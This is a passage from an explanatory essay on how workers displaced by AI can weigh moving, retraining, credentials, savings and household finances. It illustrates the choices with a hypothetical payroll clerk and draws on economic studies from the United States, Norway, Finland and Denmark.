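Suppose, with invented figures, that children from destroyed houses later earned $6,000 more on average than other children and were 30 percentage points more likely to have moved. The estimated effect of moving would be $6,000 ÷ 0.3, or $20,000. This assumes that losing the house affected later earnings only by making the family move. Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies errors, so an error of $1,000 in the earnings gap would change the estimate by more than $3,000.

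For the children, Nakamura and colleagues estimate that moving raised annual earnings by about 83% and added 3.5 years of schooling, though the true gains could be much smaller or larger. People over 25 at the time of the eruption ended up slightly worse off.

Nakamura and colleagues think some of the children gained from the move because they were badly matched to the town where they were born. A child with a talent for law, for example, would have had little use for it in a fishing town. Children could also choose their education after the move, while their parents already had skills that suited the town. The town was fairly prosperous, so the children did not gain by escaping a poor place.

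The payroll clerk, at 45, is closer to the parents. Their result doesn't directly predict hers, because they lost a house rather than a job, and payroll skills are easier to use in another town than knowledge of local fishing. But if she has children at home, they could gain from a move that does little for her pay.

### What a move costs

A move can raise one person's pay and still leave the household poorer. In Norway, among displaced women with partners, family income was down 9.7% in the second year for those who moved and 1.7% for those who stayed. For men, the figures were 7.0% and 1.6%. So, at least on average, a partner's better job doesn't explain why movers earned less.

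A partner's job also affects whether people move. Norwegians whose partners were working were less likely to move, whether or not they had lost a job themselves. When both partners lost their jobs, they became more likely to move, and the effect was about twice as large for women as for men.

To see how quickly a partner's job can change the answer, suppose that the payroll clerk has lost her job and can earn $40,000 near home or $48,000 in a city. Housing there would cost $4,000 a year more, and she would have to pay $1,500 a year for childcare that her sister now provides free. Before tax, the household gains $2,500 a year:

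$8,000 − $4,000 − $1,500 = $2,500

If the move costs $6,000, it pays for itself in a little under two and a half years. But if her partner earns $40,000 and needs six months to find a similar job in the city, the cost rises to $26,000, which the household needs more than ten years to recover. If the partner's new job also pays $2,000 a year less, the yearly gain shrinks to $500, and the move won't pay for itself before the clerk retires.

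Homeowners can face another loss if a large local employer closes and house prices fall. They may have to sell at a low price and buy in a city where prices haven't fallen. Someone who owes $170,000 on a $200,000 house would have $30,000 left after selling it and paying off the loan, but only $10,000 if the house sold for $180,000. A tenant avoids that loss and may benefit from lower rents by staying. Maczulskij and Bockerman (2023), who study Finnish workers after workplace closures, find that home ownership, regional differences in house prices and childhood family ties all strongly affect the decision to move.

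They also find that unemployment benefits linked to former earnings substantially weaken the financial incentive to move, especially for less-educated people and those in rural areas. But the benefits also give workers an income while they wait for a suitable job nearby, so they don't necessarily leave people worse off. An American whose benefits run out sooner may have to decide whether to move before she knows if such a job will appear.

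### Large labour markets and useful contacts

One reason a city may help is that it has more employers who could need a particular skill. Suppose that there are n employers within commuting distance, and each has a chance q of advertising a suitable payroll job in a given month. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one job appears is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each employer has a 2% chance of a clerk opening in a given month, a town with 10 employers has an 18% chance of at least one opening, and a city with 100 has an 87% chance. More openings also make it easier to turn down a poor match, though a city has more applicants too. If payroll software cuts each employer's chance to 0.5%, the chances fall to 5% in the town and 39% in the city. The city is still better, but a clerk who moved there expecting an opening almost every month would now wait two or three months on average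 for one to appear, and compete with other displaced clerks for it.

The Norwegian results fit the idea that large labour markets help, but they don't prove it. Displaced workers who moved to a large labour market worked less afterwards than those who stayed in one. The workers who stayed already knew the local employers, and perhaps some of their employees. Someone who lives within commuting distance of a city may be able to apply for its jobs without moving and losing that local knowledge.

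Displaced Norwegian workers who stayed in a region where they had family lost the least income, less than those who stayed without family nearby. Huttunen and colleagues suggest that relatives help people find work, because workers who don't want to leave their families have more reason to accept a low offer and would otherwise be expected to lose more. Relatives may also help by, for example, looking after children so that a parent can accept a job with longer hours.

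Former colleagues may be more useful to the payroll clerk than relatives, because they know how well she works. Some will already have moved to other employers and can tell her about a vacancy or a payroll office that is about to close. She can easily get in touch with them before her own job is in danger. If she waits for a mass layoff, dozens of her current colleagues may be asking the same people for help. It would also help her to keep up with people who have left payroll, since software that threatens her job is likely to threaten contacts who still do the same work.

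### The condition behind each move

- **Changing employer** helped when the new firm did not face the same threat as the old one.
- **Changing industry** helped workers whose skills employers elsewhere would pay for.
- **Moving town** went best for people who went to a large labour market that was still hiring.
- **Asking contacts for help** depends on knowing someone whose employer still has a job to fill.

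## Retraining and credentials

Changing employer or town helps a worker only if someone still wants her skills. Retraining is for when demand for those skills is falling everywhere. It can mean a short course of days or weeks, a longer programme of up to two years at a community college (a public American college), or a bachelor's degree of three or four years. Sector-based programmes prepare people for jobs in one industry, usually with help from its employers. An occupational licence gives legal permission to do certain work, such as nursing. A worker can also stay in her occupation and learn to use AI in it.

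### What a course has to earn

Suppose that the payroll clerk pays $6,000 in fees and loses $15,000 in pay while she studies. Afterwards she earns $4,000 a year more than she would have without the course. At a discount rate of 3%, a gain that lasts n years is worth:

4,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.03

The table subtracts her $21,000 cost:

| Years the gain lasts | Present value of the gain | After costs |
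|---|---|---|
| 4 | $14,870 | −$6,130 |
| 5 | $18,320 | −$2,680 |
| 6 | $21,670 | +$670 |
| 10 | $34,120 | +$13,120 |
| 20 | $59,510 | +$38,510 |

The worker breaks even after about six years. If AI takes over the new skill after four years, she ends up $6,130 worse off than if she had never enrolled. To break even within four years, the course would need to raise her pay by about $5,650 a year.

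She can't know the date, but she can calculate how high the risk can be before the course loses her money. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AI permanently eliminates the gain, and that she would otherwise work for another twenty years. At a 10% annual chance, she still comes out about $4,800 ahead on average. She breaks even at about 13%.

Most of her cost is lost pay, so it matters when she studies. If she would have been unemployed for those months anyway, her only cost would be the $6,000 in fees, which she would recover in less than two years. This is a reason to choose a course before a layoff but start it afterwards, provided she has something to live on and studying doesn't delay her next job.

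Retraining is worth more to a younger worker, who collects the higher pay for longer. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) gives the example of a $10,000 course that raises pay by $2,000 a year, with a discount rate of 2%. A 30-year-old with 35 years left to work gains $40,000 after costs, while a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. The older worker would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to gain as much as the younger one.

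### College courses for displaced workers

The $4,000 is the hardest number in the sum to find. The same three economists estimated such gains in *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2002; journal version 2005). They followed about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with the employer. About 16,000 of them earned community college credits, averaging about two-thirds of a year's worth.

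In the records, earning even a single credit went with a large rise in later earnings, many times larger than the rise from each further credit. One credit can't teach anyone that much, so the researchers attributed most of this first jump to selection and measured only what additional credits added. They also let each worker have a separate earnings trend, because the pay of people who took many non-technical courses had already been growing more slowly before they enrolled. Later research on two-year colleges has mostly used a simpler adjustment for fixed differences between people, as Dynarski, Jacob and Kreisman (2018) note in *How important are fixed effects and time trends in estimating returns*. The Washington researchers had found that adjustment inadequate for their data.

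Their estimates of how much a full academic year of courses raised long-run earnings were:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All courses | 9% | 13% |
| Technical courses | 14% | 29% |
| Other courses | little or nothing | little or nothing |
| All courses, workers aged 35 and over | 7% | 10% |

The technical group included mathematics, science, health professions, trades such as air-conditioner repair, and software development. The other group included humanities, basic skills, sales and business. A payroll clerk who wants a course close to her current work might well choose business, which was in the group that paid badly.

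If displacement left the clerk with a $40,000 job, the 10% average gain for older women would add $4,000 a year, the figure used in the payback calculation. A year of non-technical courses raised earnings by only about 3% to 5% for workers over 35. For her, that would be $1,200 to $2,000 a year, and recovering the same $21,000 would take 13 to 25 years.

Only about a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay. The rest came from working more hours, so the courses mainly helped people get back into steady work. The gain from extra hours depends on employers having work to offer, and it would disappear first under broad displacement.

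The study by Jacobson and colleagues probably overstates what a reluctant student would gain. Only about 15% of displaced workers took courses, and they warn that those who enrol are likely to be the ones who expect to benefit most. They also found that full-time study cut earnings by 60% for younger workers and 75% for older ones. Those figures are upper limits, since some people enrolled because they couldn't find a job.

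Even good courses replace only part of a large earnings loss. At the 7% return that economists often find for ordinary schooling, raising someone's pay by $5,000 a year requires investing about $70,000 in fees and pay lost while studying. In the Texas programme described below, the government spent $1,300 to $3,000 per person. A course that cheap could be worth taking but still add little to a displaced worker's income.

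### How long the gains last

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a more generous American programme, paid for retraining and for longer unemployment benefits during it when workers lost their jobs to imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Approved workers could receive about $10,000 a year for up to two years of training and $15,000 a year in benefits.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) estimates the effect of the programme separately from differences in the people who used it. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Two similar groups from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval, depending on which investigator handled their case. Hyman compared the later earnings of about 300,000 workers according to how lenient their investigator was. The method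 works if cases were assigned effectively at random and if investigators affected earnings only by granting or refusing help.

Workers who used the programme gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In counties with high unemployment, the programme also made people much more likely to change industry and move to another labour market.

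But the yearly gain shrank steadily, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. Hyman thinks the new skills had become obsolete. The gains faded only in states where training was short, and most trainees took vocational courses shorter than an ordinary college degree. This happened before generative AI, so it is optimistic to assume that a short course will raise earnings for the rest of a career.

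The clerk's decision could change if her raise fades over time. Suppose the $4,000 raise shrinks by $400 a year and disappears after the tenth year. Its present value is about $19,600, so she never recovers her $21,000.

The government's annual return on the programme's full cost was between 0% and 9.1%. An earlier evaluation, which matched participants with other unemployed people, had found only small effects. Hyman points out that the trainees in that evaluation finished their courses and started looking for work during a severe recession, while many people in the comparison group had found jobs before the recession began.

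A payroll clerk whose employer replaced her with software would not have qualified for trade adjustment benefits, because applicants had to show that trade had caused their job loss. Someone without such benefits may have to leave a long course before finishing it. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends that any similar help for workers displaced by AI combine training with compensation.

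### Programmes run with employers

Sector-based programmes produce the largest gains in randomised trials, which greatly reduce selection bias by assigning places by lottery. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews trials of programmes that screen applicants, teach them both an occupation and general workplace skills, and support them throughout. Earnings after training were 12% to 34% higher than in the control groups, and the gains persisted. Participants earned more mainly because they got jobs in better-paid industries and occupations.

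Providers screen applicants before the lottery, so screening doesn't bias the comparison, but it limits who can expect the same result. The trials measure the gain for applicants the providers judged likely to succeed. They also recruited low-wage workers. Someone who moves from $22,000 to $28,000 gains 27%, but the new job would be a large pay cut for a payroll clerk. She would need to find out what a programme's recent graduates earn in dollars.

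Results also varied between providers. MDRC, a research organisation, studied 2,564 people who enrolled with four providers of one such programme, WorkAdvance, between 2011 and 2013. Over the first three years, earnings rose only in some providers' programmes and only in some years.

Randomised trials of ordinary federal training show much weaker results. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, summarise earlier trials as finding no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and ten-year evaluations as suggesting that the retraining itself did not help. Such trials usually test the effect of being offered a place. They can understate the effect of completing a course, because some people who lose the lottery may pay for one themselves or find another grant, and some winners never attend. They are still the fairest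 test of what a worker can expect from accepting what a job centre offers.

Two trials from the 1980s had better results, but mostly from services other than retraining. In Texas, a programme for displaced workers raised men's earnings by about 8% and women's by nearly 34%, though only the women's gain was statistically significant. At least half of the participants received only help with looking for a job. In Buffalo, participants earned 65% more than the control group over the first six months, and only 18% of them had classroom training as their main activity. Jacobson and colleagues cite a review of these trials that found help with job search about as effective as retraining and much cheaper. A displaced clerk could reasonably try job-search help first, since she would lose no pay by doing so.

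### Two studies of one federal programme

Most federal retraining in the United States now comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). It gives some unemployed and low-income people vouchers for training, and many more only advice and job-search help. Two recent studies of its records seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether it protects people from automation.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. It compares trainees' earnings with those of similar people who received only job search help. In the latest version, before 2020, trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 more per quarter than their matches, and by 2022–24 they earned about $3,000 more. The paper attributes the increase mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the most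 common exposed jobs in the sample were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Among participants whose records include the relevant details, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry, and most of the others took work about as routine as before. They conclude that the programme helped people recover their wages but rarely moved them into work harder to automate.

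| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | Trainees, 2012–24 | All participants, 2017–23; 4.5% had formal training |
| Main comparison | Similar people who had only job search help | Participants' own jobs and pay before the programme |
| Risk measured | AI exposure | Routine tasks |
| Main result | Trainees from exposed jobs gained about $3,000 a quarter by 2022–24 | Most participants stayed in equally routine work |

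Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who was studied. More than 95% of the people in the larger study had no formal training, so it is not surprising that most of them returned to similar work. The studies also measure different risks. A cashier who becomes an office clerk may do less routine work but still be highly exposed to AI.

It is harder to tell how much of the trainees' higher pay came from training, because people often enter these programmes just after their earnings have dropped. If someone normally earns $9,000 a quarter, has her hours cut and enrols when she is earning $7,000, her pay may return to $9,000 whether or not she learns anything. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the $2,000 rise would look like an effect of the course. In the larger study, 76% of trainees earned more afterwards, but they had started with about half the earnings of other participants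 and so had more room to recover.

When Jacobs and Canedy compared trainees with similar people who had not trained, the advantage disappeared. Their index runs from −1 to 1 and gives equal weight to pay and how routine the work is. Training lowered it by only 0.009. Apprenticeships, in which an employer trains someone already on the payroll, raised it by 0.038. Both estimates are uncertain because the researchers had to use many of the same untrained people as matches more than once. The apprentices were also younger and more often employed to begin with. The index can't show how many dollars a trainee gained or lost because it combines pay and tasks.

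Hyman and colleagues' matching deals with the temporary drop in earnings more directly, since trainees and their matches had similar pay before the programme. But it can't adjust for motivation, or for a caseworker's judgement about who would do well on a course. Their figure is also the gap between trained and untrained workers, so it can grow because the untrained do worse. Jacobs and Canedy's records are consistent with that possibility. Nearly all participants were untrained, and their average real pay rose clearly in the programme years 2017 and 2018 but barely in 2022 and 2023.

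The paper's estimates have also changed between versions. The August 2025 version, with data to 2023, reported an average gain of about $1,470 a quarter for trainees from exposed jobs. It emphasised that the gain was smaller for those aiming for another exposed occupation, and suggested that employers short of applicants had become more willing to hire people with a training certificate. An intermediate version, with data to 2024, reported a rise from $900 to $2,900. The later emphasis on moves into less exposed work is compatible with the earlier explanation, because such moves are easier when employers are short of staff. If that shortage drove the gains, the $3,000 is a poor forecast for someone finishing a course in the weak hiring market of late 2026.

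Both studies also depend on the small share of records that list occupations. In the August 2025 version, 22% of training records had complete occupation codes, and in the larger study only 1.2% of all records had codes from both before and after the programme. Hyman and colleagues found that workers in states that record occupations were much like those in other states. Jacobs and Canedy, however, suspect that offices with better records also run better programmes.

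For someone deciding whether to enrol, the comparison between trainees and similar untrained people is more relevant, but its figure of $12,000 a year is far higher than most other studies would lead her to expect. In the August 2025 version, customer service representatives who retrained often moved into less exposed work as truck drivers or movers. A 45-year-old who has worked at a desk for twelve years may not want that work, or be able to do it until she retires. The chance of a good outcome also falls with age. On Jacobs and Canedy's index, 65% of participants in their early twenties improved their position, compared with 55% of those aged 45 to 49 and 47% of those in their early sixties.

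### A degree in mid-career

Danish evidence on longer courses is much more encouraging. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studied people who could no longer do their old jobs after physical accidents at work. To estimate the effect of a bachelor's degree, it compared workers whose earlier vocational training made them eligible for a programme with similarly injured workers who were not eligible. The degree moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, in which they earned 25% more than before the accident. In a 2023 draft, the researchers calculated that public subsidies for these degrees paid for themselves four times over.

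Retraining had benefits beyond pay. Humlum and Plato estimate in *Reskilling and Resilience* that it prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that the effect on their partners was about as large. Partners became more likely to work, and couples more likely to separate, perhaps because the partner no longer felt obliged to stay.

The degrees built on what people already knew. An injured builder, for instance, might study construction management. He is no longer strong enough for his old job, but employers still want people who understand building sites, and the degree lets him use that knowledge at a desk. AI could instead leave the payroll clerk healthy but reduce demand for her knowledge. The degree that builds most naturally on payroll, such as accounting, leads to more office work.

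Danish students also pay almost nothing in tuition, and injured workers receive a basic income while they retrain. Humlum told the American Economic Association that the programmes were neither short nor cheap, and that large returns required an ambitious investment. In the United States, the worker would have to make much of that investment herself.

Suppose, with invented costs, that the payroll clerk takes a three-year degree with total fees of $30,000 and then matches the Danish result by earning $62,500. If she leaves her present $50,000 job to study, the degree costs her $180,000 in fees and lost pay and raises her earnings by $12,500 a year. She recovers the cost about nineteen years after graduating, at 67. If she has already been displaced and could otherwise earn only $40,000, the cost falls to $150,000, the gain rises to $22,500 a year, and she breaks even less than eight years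 after graduating. A long degree can therefore make sense for a displaced worker even if it would not have justified leaving a secure job.

### Skill, signal or permission

A credential can raise pay because the course made its holder better at the work. It can also signal to employers that she was already able or persistent, even if the course taught her little. Or the law may bar anyone without the credential from doing the work, which limits competition and keeps pay up. AI threatens each of these advantages differently.

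The Washington results suggest that employers paid more for skills than for the signal a credential sends. If they had paid mainly for the signal, finishing a degree should have raised earnings more than taking the same courses without finishing. Jacobson and colleagues found no such extra gain for men, and both men and women gained from completing only a few courses. But very few of these workers finished a degree or certificate, so the test is weak.

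Hyman and colleagues' suggestion about employers short of applicants is a signalling explanation. An employer with fifty good applicants can ignore someone from an unrelated occupation, but one with only three may consider her, and a certificate may persuade the employer to hire her. On this view, a course helps displaced workers least in a slump, when they most need it.

Licensing probably explains some of the gains in healthcare. In the August 2025 version of the paper, nursing assistants who retrained earned more, while their work remained about as exposed to AI as before. The researchers think many had obtained a license and become registered nurses. But Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of WIOA participants go into low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, that offer little chance of promotion.

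A skill loses its value once AI can do the task well and cheaply. A signal can fail even if the job doesn't change, for example if AI makes coursework so easy that passing proves little. A licence lasts as long as the law does, which may make it the most durable of the three if AI advances suddenly. But it only permits its holder to do the work and doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Truck driving, which requires a special licence, was the most common occupation among WIOA trainees after their courses, at 16%. Self-driving trucks could leave many of these drivers without work even if the licensing rules stayed the same.

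Computing is a useful test of advice about safe subjects. Software development was among the technical courses that paid so well in Washington in the 1990s, and for years afterwards it was standard advice for people worried about automation. Computing jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. Someone who started a four-year degree in 2019 graduated in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The Census Bureau paper on recent graduates found lower initial employment and earnings among those with the most exposed degrees, though these include more than computing. The advice hasn't clearly failed, since official projections still show computing jobs growing faster than average over the next decade. But a weak first few years can cost a graduate a great deal, and long-run growth in the occupation won't necessarily make up for it.

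A long course is risky because employers may want different skills by the time the worker finishes. She can reduce the risk by choosing a course that has value even if she stops halfway. For example, a nursing student who can work as a licensed practical nurse after one year has a usable qualification if she can't afford the rest of the programme. Before paying, she should also ask local employers whether they have hired people from that course in the past year. WIOA vouchers cover more than 75,000 programmes, but Jacobs and Canedy report that there are no comparable figures on how well those programmes perform.

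### AI skills in the present job

The cheapest form of retraining is learning to use AI in one's current occupation. One result from the August 2025 version of Hyman and colleagues' paper seems to be evidence against it. Trainees from exposed jobs who aimed for an "AI-intensive" occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all trainees from exposed jobs.

But the paper calls any occupation with above-median exposure "AI-intensive", so a cashier who trained as a bookkeeper in 2015 could count as moving into AI-intensive work without having used an AI tool. The result is a warning about moving from one exposed occupation to another, and has little bearing on whether a payroll clerk should learn to supervise an AI agent. The latest version attributes a smaller part of the recent gains to programmes teaching skills that complement AI.

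Some employers provide this training themselves. The same paper cites a survey in which firms that adopted AI were retraining staff faster than they were changing headcount. In a Danish survey of workers in jobs exposed to ChatGPT, 43% named the need for more training as the largest obstacle to using it. Americans may also have access to public money, since the US Department of Labor (2025) issued guidance encouraging states to use WIOA funds for AI literacy.

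A short course can be worth its price even if it reduces a worker's risk of displacement only slightly. Suppose the payroll clerk pays $300 for one and studies in the evenings, so she loses no pay. Displacement would cost her about $70,400 over ten years. If the course cut her chance of losing the job from 2% to 1.5% for a single year, it would save her about $350 on average. The size of that reduction is an assumption, but the example shows that a $300 course can be a good buy even if she has to take another next year. A $21,000 course, by contrast, is a bad buy if AI makes it obsolete in four years.

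A payroll worker would learn most by practising tasks that her employer still pays people to do, such as finding the errors in an automated payroll run or explaining a disputed overtime payment. This could make her the obvious person to keep if the payroll department shrinks, unless her colleagues have all learned the same things.

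## Savings and household income

A worker who loses her job needs money to live on while she retrains, moves or spends months searching for work. Savings let her keep paying for food and housing, and may let her turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. The evidence that savings protect spending is strong, but the evidence that they lead to better-paid work is much weaker.

### Spending during unemployment

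*Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used anonymised bank records to follow 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. It focused on everyday purchases, such as groceries, fuel and haircuts, in 17 states where benefits lasted six months. Spending fell 6% when people lost their jobs, then less than 1% a month while they received benefits. When the benefits ran out, it fell another 12%.

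That last drop is surprising because people could see months ahead that their benefits would end, and could have prepared by cutting back a little each month. Instead, many households spent roughly what came in, including about a third of those still unemployed at that point in Ganong and Noel's preferred model. When benefits ended, households cut back on groceries, medical co-payments and drugstore purchases. Their spending stayed low for at least five months, so they were not just using up food they had already bought.

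Households with more liquid assets (money they could spend at once) relative to their usual spending cut back less, both at job loss and when benefits ended. Savings may not explain all of this difference, since people who had saved may also have been better at budgeting. Manning and Aguirre cite Andersen and colleagues (2023), who found that Danish households cut spending by only 30% of the income they lost after displacement, and that liquid balances provided half of their self-insurance.

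Ganong and Noel calculate that paying benefits for longer would do four times as much to steady people's spending as paying more each month, because spending is lowest after benefits end. The same reasoning applies to a worker's own savings. Suppose the payroll clerk spends $3,400 a month, receives $1,900 a month in benefits for six months and has $6,000 saved. If she doesn't cut back, her savings run out after four months, and her benefits end two months later, leaving her with no income. If she spreads her savings and benefits over eight months, she can spend $2,175 a month.

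### Waiting for a better job

Many people who lose their jobs can't afford to wait for a better offer. Nearly half of Americans who lost their jobs reported having no liquid wealth at the time, according to Chetty's *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008). Economists had long known that higher unemployment benefits lengthen unemployment, and they usually attributed this to benefits reducing the reward for finding work. Chetty argued that benefits also let people keep looking when they would otherwise have to take the first job available.

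Severance pay helps separate these explanations. A worker keeps it even if she starts a new job the next day, so it doesn't reduce her reward for finding one. Chetty found that people who received severance pay, worth about $4,000 on average, searched for substantially longer than those who didn't. The difference appeared only among households with few assets, which suggests that the money mattered because they had little else to live on. Employers don't give severance at random, but the result held after he adjusted for income, occupation and time in the job. Combining this result with evidence from changes in state benefits, he attributed about 60% of the effect of benefits on time unemployed to the extra cash they provide.

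These results show that cash lengthens the search, not that the next job pays more. Manning and Aguirre's review of the research on pay is discouraging:

- Card and colleagues (2007) found that severance worth two months' pay allowed people to search longer but did not raise their later wages by any meaningful amount.
- Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that nine extra weeks of benefits in Austria raised wages in the next job by 0.5%, or $200 a year on a $40,000 salary.
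- Schmieder and colleagues (2016) found that longer benefits in Germany lowered later wages.

Cash may do more for job security. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) found that displacement made people 19% less likely to have a permanent job within a year, and 12% less likely after five years. This effect was significantly smaller for workers who received a lump sum, and the money helped those who had been short of cash about twice as much.

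The clerk therefore shouldn't hold out for higher pay without a specific reason to expect it. Suppose she has an offer of $38,000 and thinks another three months of searching would bring one of $40,000. While she receives benefits, waiting costs her about $3,800 before tax, which the higher salary would repay in just under two years. After her benefits end, the same wait costs $9,500 and takes nearly five years to repay. In the United States, refusing a suitable job can also end benefits, so she should check the rules before turning one down.

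Savings also can't replace the pay a displaced worker may keep losing for years after she finds a new job. If the clerk's next job pays $10,000 a year less, even $36,200 in savings would cover the difference for less than four years. She can use that time to cut her spending gradually, for example by waiting until her lease ends to move somewhere cheaper, but eventually she has to live on the lower salary.

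### A partner's pay

A partner's wages keep coming in after unemployment benefits stop, so they help protect against a long job search. Chetty used the number of earners in a household as one sign of how well it could cope without a wage. Among the households he judged least able to cope, a 10% rise in benefits lengthened unemployment by 7% to 10%. The effect was much smaller in the other households.

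The partner may also be able to work more. Someone paid $20 an hour who goes from 25 to 35 hours a week earns about an extra $870 a month before tax, or roughly $6,900 over eight months. But Huttunen and colleagues' Norwegian figures show little sign that partners usually make up the loss. Among displaced people who didn't move, family income fell slightly more than it would have if both partners had earned the same amount and the other partner's pay hadn't changed. This comparison is rough because the figures for earnings and family income cover slightly different groups, and family income includes more than wages.

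A second income protects the household less if the same event could end both jobs. Suppose each partner has a 5% chance of losing their job in a given year. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both lose their jobs is 0.25%, or one in 400. If one partner's risk rises to 25% in years when the other loses their job, perhaps because they both do office work for the same employer, the chance is 1.25%, five times as high. The couple can reduce this risk if one of them moves to a different kind of work. It makes sense for the partner who would lose less pay to move.

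In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work.

### Mortgages and other debt

Fixed costs make a fall in income harder to absorb. If $1,400 of the clerk's $3,400 in spending goes on her mortgage, she can cut only the other $2,000. To reduce her total spending by 15%, she has to cut everything else by about a quarter.

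Many households have little saved to cover such costs. In a 2026 survey reported in The Korea Daily's *Job Anxiety Is Making Americans Pull Back on Spending*, only 55% of workers had emergency savings for housing costs, and 34% had no emergency savings. Of those who felt insecure in their jobs, 28% had struggled to pay for housing on time. Job insecurity may not have caused this difficulty, since low-paid workers are more likely to have both problems.

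Paying off debt is a good use of spare money if it lowers the bills the clerk would face without a job. Suppose she owes $4,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and has $4,000 in an account that pays 4%. Paying off the card saves her $720 a year and removes a monthly payment. But it also leaves her without cash, and she may not be able to borrow again once she is unemployed. A reasonable compromise is to keep a month or two of spending in the account and put the rest towards the card.

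Extra mortgage payments usually help less in an emergency than savings do. With an ordinary American fixed-rate loan, paying an extra $10,000 shortens the loan but generally leaves next month's payment the same. The clerk would own more of her house, but she might have to sell it or borrow against it to get the money back. For someone worried about her job, that $10,000 is more useful in a savings account, even if it earns less interest there than the mortgage costs.

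### How much cash to hold

The clerk can estimate her target like this:

cash target = (months without pay × monthly spending) − (months of benefits × monthly benefit) − (months without pay × other monthly household income)

Her $1,900 benefit is about 46% of her pay before tax, close to the typical American rate. If she has no other household income, an eight-month search requires:

(8 × $3,400) − (6 × $1,900) = $15,800

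A fourteen-month search requires $36,200. The target more than doubles because she needs $1,500 a month from savings while she receives benefits, but the full $3,400 a month after the sixth month. If a partner contributed $1,500 a month throughout, she would need only $3,800 for the shorter search and $15,200 for the longer one.

Her target also depends on where she lives. When Ganong and Noel collected their data, benefits lasted four months in Florida and six in most other states they studied, while Danish benefits can last up to two years. The table keeps her benefit at $1,900 a month and changes only how long it lasts:

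| Benefits last up to | Eight-month search | Fourteen-month search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $19,600 | $40,000 |
| 6 months | $15,800 | $36,200 |
| 24 months | $12,000 | $21,000 |

Monthly unemployment benefits vary by state, and Florida's replaced a smaller share of household income. A worker should look up her state's current rules, including how long the first payment takes. That payment usually arrived a few weeks after the job ended, so even someone who expects to find work quickly needs some cash.

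To choose between the two targets, the clerk needs an idea of how likely a long search is. In Ganong and Noel's data, 19% of people still unemployed in the month before benefits ended found a job that month. If she had that chance every month, the probability that she would still be searching after n months would be:

(1 − 0.19)ⁿ

This gives her a 19% chance of still being out of work after eight months and a 5% chance after fourteen. If weak hiring halved her monthly chance of finding a job, those figures would be 45% and 25%. In practice, the monthly chance changes during a search, but the calculation shows why eight months of cash could be ample in a good job market and inadequate in a bad one.

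Either target is a lot of money for someone on $50,000 a year. Allwork.Space's *Job market anxiety rises as 42% of Americans worry* (2026) describes a household survey in which only 63% of Americans said they had the cash for an unexpected $400 expense. If the clerk takes home $3,500 a month and spends $3,400, she would need more than thirteen years to save $15,800, ignoring interest. If she cuts her spending to $3,100, she saves $400 a month instead of $100 and also needs less to live on without a job. Her eight-month target falls to $13,400, and she reaches it in less than three years.

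### Would faster growth be a reason to save less?

Transformative AI could also make people much richer, and someone who expects to be rich soon has less reason to save now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to interest rates. They consider two extreme outcomes, in which AI either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People who expected either outcome would want to save less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

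The basic relationship is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth rate of the economy, or more precisely of people's spending. The term ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they might not live to see it, and σ measures how much they dislike large changes in their spending over time. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With these values, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

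Some evidence suggests that people adjust their plans to the future in this way. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Chow and colleagues also found that countries' long-term interest rates tend to rise with expected growth. None of these data include growth near 30%.

For a worker, the main weakness of the argument is that g could be high for the economy but negative for her. The 31% example assumes that everyone knows growth is coming and shares in it. Chow and colleagues recognise that if only a small elite expected to become rich, everyone else might go on saving. They still expect interest rates to rise, because wealthy investors have more influence on financial markets, and they doubt that 30% growth could happen without benefits across the economy. But those benefits could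 come as cheaper goods or higher profits, and a clerk without wages or shares might have little money to spend.

Uncertainty can be a reason to save even for someone whose income is expected to rise on average. Economists call this precautionary saving. Suppose the clerk has $50,000 to live on in one period and an equal chance of $100,000 or $20,000 in the next. Her average future income is $60,000. If she were certain to receive that amount and could borrow without interest, she would borrow $5,000 and spend $55,000 in each period. With the uncertain income, she would instead save about $7,000, again assuming that a given percentage cut in spending always hurts equally. The extra spending in the good case matters less to her than having to live on $20,000 in the bad one.

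### Would wealth decide who gains from AI?

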